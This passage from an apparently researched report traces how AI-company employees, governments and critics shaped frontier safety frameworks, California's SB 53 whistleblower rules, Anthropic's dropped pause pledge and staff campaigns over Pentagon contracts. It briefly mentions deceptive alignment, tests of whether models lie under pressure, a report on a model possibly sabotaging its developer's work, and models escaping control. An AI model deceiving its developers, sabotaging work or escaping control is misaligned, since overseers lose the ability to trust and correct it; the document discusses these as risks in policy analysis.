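| Company | First framework | Safety staff at the time | Public staff campaign | Outside trigger |
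|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Founders and many researchers | None known | White House promises, British summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Three teams, including Preparedness | None for a framework; the November letter concerned Altman | The same, plus Anthropic's RSP |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Team, alignment researchers | None for a framework; a letter that month opposed military contracts | British request, Seoul summit |
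| Microsoft | February 2025 | Responsible-AI office, team that attacks models to find flaws | None for a framework; earlier letters opposed military and immigration contracts | Seoul promise |
| Meta | February 2025 | Few known to work on catastrophic risk | None known | Seoul promise |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Few known to work on catastrophic risk | None for a framework; a 2018 letter opposed selling face recognition to police | Seoul promise |
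| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Small team and an outside adviser | None inside; rivals' researchers criticised it in July 2025 | Seoul promise, then European rules |

No employees at the seven companies are known to have publicly demanded a framework before their employer published one. Some may have asked privately, but no memo or petition like the ones over Project Maven has become public.

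The dates still fit staff pressure as an explanation fairly well up to May 2024, since the three companies that had published frameworks by then all employed people to study catastrophic risk. The later dates fit better with a promise that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI had made to governments, since all four published in the month it fell due.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how the company's safeguards would keep risks below them. If no safeguard was enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model. AGORA's *Frontier AI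 Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups the promises under three outcomes, which cover managing the risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about it. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The commitments were voluntary, and there was reason to doubt that companies would keep them. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let outsiders test their models before release, but three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to an April 2024 report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Companies did better on the Seoul promise, but not all of them kept it. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, fewer than had signed in Seoul.

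The promise and its deadline are enough to explain why Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have a framework. The companies needed people competent to write the document, but they didn't need a staff revolt or a large group of worried researchers.

Safety researchers may still have influenced these companies indirectly. In the Seoul text, governments asked for thresholds, safeguards and a point at which the company stops, the structure that METR and Anthropic had published eight months earlier. If governments borrowed it from them, a few researchers helped shape Amazon's policy without working there. Without a working example, governments would probably still have asked for something, but they might have settled for a vaguer promise.

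Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, also adopted a policy early, which METR noted in its comparison of the first frameworks. Magic promised not to release its most advanced models without first testing them for dangerous capabilities. Because the company had so few employees, it is hard to separate staff pressure from the founders' own views.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), a blog post by three of its senior staff, describes how the framework would work. The company would first identify how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so, which DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels. It would then test its models for early signs of these abilities and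 apply a plan of safeguards when a test gave a warning. The first levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

Dragan and colleagues credit the Frontier Safety Team with coordinating work on the framework across the company. The team had also built tests, mainly for models that act on their own, and tried them on DeepMind's best models. It had published a paper on the tests, with forecasts of what future models would be able to do. This is good evidence that safety staff shaped the document, though the people giving the credit were senior managers in the same field. DeepMind employed the team to do this work, so the team's role is not evidence of protest.

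Sutskever and Leike announced their departures from OpenAI on 14 May, and DeepMind's framework appeared three days later, on the same day Leike gave his reasons. DeepMind could not have designed and tried out its tests in that time. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that DeepMind had been working on early-warning systems for over a year. It also planned to discuss the framework in Seoul the following week, he wrote, which explains the date much better than the resignations do.

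In a letter dated 16 May, about 200 DeepMind employees asked the company to end its contracts with armed forces. The letter did not shape the framework, which came out a day later and doesn't cover military contracts.

The text does contain a sign of the British government's request. Dragan and colleagues write that the framework follows the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the government's term from 2023.

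The first version was not strict, despite the expert staff. Albergotti found it light on technical detail about how DeepMind would run the tests. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* was blunter, and noted that the document was only six pages long. DeepMind planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew sixfold, with warnings set at least six times below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of the warning at one test could therefore reach the dangerous level by the next, with almost six times as much effective compute. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase with the same sixfold buffer, which left a 1.5-fold margin in the worst case. DeepMind also wanted to weigh safeguards against a model's benefits, and warned that safeguards might slow innovation.

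The next version of the framework, which Google's specialists maintained, came out on 4 February 2025, shortly before the summit in France. It added measures against deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). In deceptive alignment, a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Alignment researchers had worried about this problem for years, and few other people would have thought to include it. On the same day, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons, a pledge its wider workforce had won.

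### The criticism of xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed its own deadline. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months but did not deliver it. On 9 July it released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models available, without publishing a report on its safety tests.

Researchers at competing companies publicly criticized xAI's release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the handling of safety irresponsible and asked what testing xAI had done. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. He acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults too, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for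 dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

Marks and Barak were asking xAI for something that most of the industry had promised to do, though they had an obvious interest in making a competitor look careless. Their own employers had also lapsed recently. In April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model, and Google had been slow to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter on the AI industry.

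On 20 August, xAI published a final framework and a short report on Grok 4. The report answered the narrow complaint about missing documentation, but the framework was less convincing. To guard against loss of control, xAI relied mainly on a test of whether models lie under pressure, and would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases. For biological weapons, it would release a model that answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions. This test measures refusals rather than knowledge, so a model that could help build a weapon would pass if it refused reliably, even though anyone who got past the refusals or stole the weights could use all of its knowledge.

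The criticism came about five weeks before the framework, so it could have prompted it, but there are other explanations. The final version was already three months overdue, and on 31 July xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a framework. The critics more likely influenced the report on Grok 4, because they had asked for it. Marks and Barak didn't work for xAI, so they couldn't threaten to leave. At most they could embarrass the company and make it less attractive to the researchers it wanted to hire.

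A founder's belief that AI is dangerous does not seem to be enough to produce a careful policy. Musk had been warning about AI and human extinction for a decade, yet xAI was not among the first companies to have one. Anthropic's founders shared his worry, but they also had the expertise to turn it into tests, and they spent months drafting their policy themselves.

### Did staff make the frameworks better?

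Two organisations graded the companies in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both Meta and xAI a D. The companies with the most safety staff got the best of these grades, though none did well. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the companies' risk management at 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Meta scored slightly higher than DeepMind despite having far fewer known safety researchers. OpenAI credited Meta's framework for some of its own criteria, so a company without much of a safety team could still contribute good ideas.

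The graders also share many of safety researchers' concerns, and some come from the same circles. A company that employs safety researchers will tend to write the kind of document the graders reward, whether or not it makes the models safer.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, after losing many of its safety staff, so its versions from before and after those losses can be compared. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over the Preparedness team from Mądry in July 2024, left that role a few weeks before the revision was published and became an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing the revision. By then, OpenAI had divided the Preparedness work among several teams and put decisions about safeguards under the Safety Advisory Group. Its leader, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years and had led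 the group for two months.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering, and the new text dropped that promise. An ordinary model may do badly at a task that it could master with a little extra training. If a thief or a customer could provide that training, testing only the ordinary model underestimates the danger.

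The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Even so, the clause ties OpenAI's policy to the behaviour of its least careful competitor.

One would expect both changes from a company that had lost many of the people likely to resist them, but competition alone could also explain the changes. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, a description the company's spokesperson called unfair. The new text is clearer about who makes which decisions, so the remaining staff may have improved some parts while losing arguments about others.

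OpenAI's safety leadership had turned over too. Five of the original members of its Safety and Security Committee, set up in May 2024, were senior technical or security staff. Obsolete found that only two still held the same or similar jobs less than a year later. One former senior employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

Another former employee described a more basic obstacle to defending a framework from inside: "I could never really tell what we had promised". OpenAI kept details of its safety procedures within separate groups, so employees could be unaware of a promise and therefore unable to object if the company broke it.

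### From the open letter to California law

Legislators acted on the staff's demands for protection more readily than companies acted on any about thresholds. In the Right to Warn letter, staff had complained that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and got little help from the law.

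California's first attempt was SB 1047, which would have protected AI whistleblowers and required safety measures. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first the new bill dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duty to publish frameworks that summer, after an expert group convened by Newsom reported on AI policy. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

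California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. They must explain, among other things, how they set thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

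A company that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since an undemanding framework is easier to comply with.

The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but that some were not reporting consistently enough. The legislature built on documents that safety researchers had drafted two years earlier.

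### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The strongest new protection goes to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model. Even if the company has broken no law, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists and results from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

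The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

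*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, shows how narrow these protections are. A risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Neither would hundreds of deaths caused by one model in separate incidents, nor a cyberattack of any scale that a person ordered. An employee who can't calculate the likely damage may decide it's safer to keep quiet.

Existing California law also protects employees who report illegal acts, which makes the overall picture less lopsided.

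| Who reports | What they report | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A lawful activity that creates a catastrophic risk | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Any employee | A false public statement about the company's framework | Yes, because SB 53 makes the statement illegal |
| Any employee | A product that illegally discriminates | Yes, under the older law |
| Any employee | A lawful product that harms users one at a time | No |
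| Contractor | Any of these | Generally no |

Catastrophic risk is therefore the only danger that a California employee can report to the authorities without pointing to a broken law. An employee who finds that a hiring model illegally rejects candidates because of their ethnicity is already protected, but one who believes that a chatbot is making vulnerable users more ill may not be, unless a law forbids it. The difference is partly practical, because many present harms were already illegal and helping a model escape its developers was not.

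SB 53's reporting rules match some of what the letter's signatories wanted. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses. But the law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to an independent organisation, even after other routes have failed. Its definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention former employees, who made up most of the letter's signatories.

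Under SB 53, a covered employee who is punished after making a report has to show only that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This could have changed a dispute like Leopold Aschenbrenner's in 2024, in which he attributed his firing to his memo to the board and OpenAI attributed it to a leak. OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone, though he would first have had to show that weak security created a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

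A court can stop retaliation early, and the employee can recover damages and legal costs. But the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which LawAI doubts would deter a company with over half a billion dollars in revenue. LawAI also notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. In January 2026 it counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Others have probably crossed the computing threshold since, as models have grown.

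### The federal bill and the European channel

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and senators from both parties introduced a federal bill that would go further, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In its announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons complained that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged people from talking to the government. The signatories had made the same complaint in their letter less than a year earlier.

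The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve at least 50 victims. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives chatbots that reinforce users' delusions as an example of the harm at stake, so the bill could cover some present harms that SB 53 leaves out.

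The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on 5 November 2026. Twenty-two groups had written to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it did not name the bills. If Congress doesn't pass the Act before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

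Congress could also override California. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules, the office of its co-author Lori Trahan told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

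In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Under the Act's original timetable, protection under the Union's general whistleblower directive began on 2 August 2026 for people who report such breaches. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and relatives whom an employer might punish. LawAI considers the coverage of relatives important in a region like the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. A report must involve a suspected breach of the law but need not involve mass casualties, so the channel can take complaints about present harm as well as catastrophic risk.

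## January to June 2026: weaker pledges and disputes over military and commercial use

Legislators had begun to protect AI employees who reported dangers, but companies could still rewrite their own promises. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped the pause pledge, its promise to stop training or releasing a model if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic probably employed more safety researchers for its size than any competitor, so the change counts against the view that such staff keep frameworks strict.

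### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had told the public that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable. Outsiders believed this. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood it to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control.

The pledge had always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only extreme emergencies. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic widened it in the second version, in October 2024, to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this in a footnote, which may be why many readers thought the pledge was absolute.

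| Subject | Before February 2026 | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless the exception applies | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risks acceptable | No special requirement |
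| A model that doubles the pace of AI progress | Stricter security and a written argument | Anthropic pursues the relevant goals in its safety plan |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The main change was to its requirements for more capable models, which had started out strict but could be relaxed if competitors were careless. The new policy starts with modest requirements, and Anthropic adds stricter ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

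Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which the company calls ambitious but not binding. A Risk Report describes how dangerous Anthropic's models are, including some used only internally, and explains why the company decided to continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the argument for continuing depends partly on how little Anthropic adds to the risk that other developers already create. Outside review is required only if the models are extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version.

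Employees with standard security clearance can read the full Risk Reports. This could be important for staff influence, because employees can now compare the company's private reasoning with what it tells the public.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explained that capability thresholds had been much harder to apply than the company expected. Its main example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a test of knowledge doesn't prove that a model can help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More capable models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

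The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it thought a pause would persuade nobody when the evidence was this unclear. It also thought that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the highest security requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND's conclusion that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable states.

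Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in a personal post. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous ability or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to get worse. The company's leaders thought models could well reach those thresholds within two years.

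Any pause pledge has a serious conflict of interest, because the people who decide whether a model is dangerous work for the company that loses money if they say yes. A stricter penalty makes the promise look stronger but also gives them more reason to find the model safe. A company can weaken the penalty, as Anthropic did, or keep it and reduce the conflict by letting outsiders run the tests and make the decision. Karnofsky said Anthropic was trying out external review but had little experience with it and struggled to find reviewers without ties to its staff.

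The simplest reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead".

### The case against the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the rewrite mainly as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. Karnofsky answered such complaints by saying that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepted that it was responsible for the impression that the pledge was binding. His reply is accurate, but outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome, and they might fairly ask why the Roadmap would last any longer.

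A commenter made a better argument, comparing the pledge to nuclear deterrence. A country threatens to retaliate in order to prevent an attack, even though retaliating after one would do no good. Similarly, a believable promise to pause might have led other companies or governments to cooperate before Anthropic reached the threshold. Showing that a pause would be unhelpful in 2026 is therefore not enough, because the race might have gone differently if everyone had believed the promise in 2023. Karnofsky doubted this because he thought some companies close behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity. It is hard to see why they would have felt differently three years earlier.

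The timing also looks bad, because the new policy removed a requirement just as it was about to matter. The old policy required a written argument about the risks once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do this, but that it was becoming hard to be sure. However, Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

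Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believed no company could be safe alone. Still, they narrowly supported the change. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly, and the last was the most honest.

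### Did Anthropic's safety staff support it?

At least some of Anthropic's safety staff wrote the weaker RSP. Karnofsky, who had joined full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and reported to the officer in charge of it, used his role as drafter to remove its most demanding promise. He thought the old requirements took safety researchers away from more useful work. He was not a typical employee, since he was married to Anthropic's president, but he still counted as safety staff.

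There are only hints of dissent. Karnofsky mentioned "a fair amount of discussion", particularly within the company, about whether the Roadmap would motivate people as effectively as the old commitments had. He also called the rewrite a very long and effortful process, which could mean colleagues resisted it or just that many people had to approve it. No Anthropic employee is known to have resigned that spring over the lost pledge, and no petition to restore it became public.

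A commenter who appears to work at Anthropic wrote that easily a dozen people would quit and become whistleblowers if the company hid serious evidence of danger to avoid regulation. This is one person's guess, but it may mean that employees could accept Anthropic continuing with a risky model as long as it told the truth about the risk.

Some possible recruits reacted more strongly. In an online thread started by Mahajan, a group who were apparently fellows of Astra, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote that many of them were now much more nervous about working for Anthropic. One person in the thread said that almost none of them had expected the company to pause, but that they had lost confidence in its leaders' judgement because better leaders would have changed the policy sooner and more clearly. The same person had seen Anthropic employees discuss the change, but thought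 those employees cared more at the time about the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

This weakens the hiring argument for strict frameworks, because the pledge can't have attracted many researchers if they never believed it. One critic claimed that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, but Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples.

The researchers who did value it also had little leverage over Anthropic. OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model, so a researcher who left Anthropic in protest would not have found a stricter promise at OpenAI.

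Staff seem to have had more power over the safeguards than over the pledge. Karnofsky credits the old RSP with Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Building them took help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave safety staff a reason to insist on it. They could get that help because a filter was affordable and the company's leaders wanted it. A pause of several years would have threatened the company's survival, and many safety staff apparently agreed with management that it would be a mistake.

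The new system has produced some results. In February Anthropic set a goal of doing at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its biological and chemical filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic assessed its own performance, and a goal it can meet early requires much less sacrifice than a pause.

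In April Anthropic added a sentence to the RSP clarifying that it remained free to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it did so in November, suspending the general release of new advanced models. A company can evidently pause without a pledge, but its leaders then decide when the pause starts and ends. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei still defended the rewrite that autumn as necessary for flexibility.

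### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

On 9 February, fifteen days before Anthropic published the new RSP, Mrinank Sharma announced that he was leaving the company. He had led a team that researched safeguards, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a public letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, in himself, at the company and in society.

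Sharma's letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt uneasy about the pressures of the job. He named no policy, product or decision that had made him leave, made no demands of Anthropic, and wrote warmly about his colleagues. He could well have known about the change to the pause pledge, since Karnofsky had been working on it for a year, but the letter doesn't show that he was protesting against it.

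### Advertising, adult content and a police referral at OpenAI

OpenAI's disputes that winter concerned present harm. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked there for two years, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Explaining her decision in the New York Times on 11 February, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden motive. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but feared that a company dependent on advertising would gradually weaken those rules, as she thought Facebook had done. She didn't consider advertising wrong in itself.

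OpenAI had promised to label advertisements, prevent them from influencing answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig wanted more, such as an independent body with real power over how the company used people's data, or subsidies from business customers so that free users needn't see advertisements. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Her case suggests that a single resignation can do little to stop a company from pursuing a new source of income, even when the person gives clear reasons and proposes alternatives.

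The dispute over adult content is harder to interpret. OpenAI planned to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had doubted whether the company could keep such material away from teenagers or block child-exploitation content. OpenAI had dismissed her in January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

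Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. The accusation could be genuine even if managers were glad to see her go. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after concerns among employees and investors. If so, the product's opponents got what they wanted about two months after one of the most senior of them lost her job. Investors' doubts may have mattered more than employees' doubts, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to focus on other products.

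The most serious case involved an 18-year-old who killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the killer's conversations about gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged managers to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because its standard for a referral was a credible and imminent plan to hurt people, and it did not see one.

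After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would use more flexible criteria for reporting accounts, set up a direct contact with the police and try harder to catch banned users who opened new accounts. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. The change matches what some employees had wanted and failed to get eight months earlier, but its immediate causes were the eight deaths and the government's anger.

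The employees may also have faced a difficult decision. A company that reports every violent conversation would report many novelists and people who are merely upset to the police, and some users might stop asking for help. The criteria still depended on a judgement, and the staff who wanted a referral had no way to take the decision to anyone outside the company. Their concern would probably not have qualified for the special protection for catastrophic risks under California's SB 53, because a shooting by one person falls well short of the scale of harm in the law's definition.

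### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest staff campaign of these months concerned military use. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors.

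Anthropic's leaders set these limits, and there is no sign that their employees had to push them. Staff at Google and OpenAI did press their own leaders, asking them in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" to keep refusing the same two uses. The staff argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in.

The number of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of the signatories gave their names. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026).

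The 573 Google employees were roughly 0.3% of the workforce of its parent company, which has about 190,000 employees, compared with almost 5% for the petition against Project Maven in 2018. The 93 at OpenAI were a larger share of a much smaller company, but a far smaller share than the nearly unanimous staff who had brought Altman back. The researchers who build the models may still have been well represented. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees separately asked Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, for the same limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

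The campaign was unusual because employees of more than one company took part. A single company that refuses a contract can lose it to a rival, as Google lost Maven to Palantir. If employees at every capable company refuse together, the government has no other supplier. Unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft made a similar appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). When Anthropic challenged the government in court, employees of Google and OpenAI, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

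### OpenAI's and Google's contracts

The attempt at a common refusal failed almost immediately. On the night of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said it respected limits much like Anthropic's. But the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, and critics pointed out that existing law lets the government buy and analyse large amounts of data about Americans.

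Three days later OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Employees probably contributed to the change, since the new wording matches one of the letter's two demands and came within days. But the public was also angry at OpenAI and many users were switching to Claude, which could have produced the same change.

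Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned on 7 March despite the amendment. She objected largely to the speed of the decision, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept the contract.

Google later had a similar outcome. In late April more than 600 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google could not know how the armed forces used its models on networks it couldn't see. Within about a day The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included some of the employees' language, stating that the models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human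 oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

In 2018 Google's employees stopped a small contract that few people outside the company cared about. By 2026 the government had shown what it would do to a company that refused, and Google no longer had a published weapons pledge that its staff could hold it to.

### The DeepMind union

Google DeepMind staff in London sought union recognition as a more permanent form of pressure. In a vote announced in May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted supported asking Google for recognition. The joint bid with another union, Unite, would cover about 1,000 employees. The organisers wanted an independent ethics body, and they wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

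The 98% vote shows that the union's members were united, but it is weak evidence of what other employees wanted, because people who join a union are likely to want one. The vote also didn't oblige Google to negotiate. If an employer in Britain refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition where enough of the workforce supports it.

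Statutory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so even a successful application would not force Google to discuss military contracts. Recognition would give staff an organisation that survives individual resignations, legal protection for its members and the option of a lawful strike over working conditions. The organisers' demand for a right to refuse projects may have the best chance of success, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work. That right would also let researchers with scarce skills refuse to work on a project without leaving the company.

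## July to December 2026: calls for a slowdown, resignations and dismissals

In the first half of 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their managers to refuse certain military work, mostly without success. From July, the main subject was loss of control over AI. Many senior managers now agreed with their staff, at least in public, which makes it harder to tell who was influencing whom.

### The Hugging Face breach

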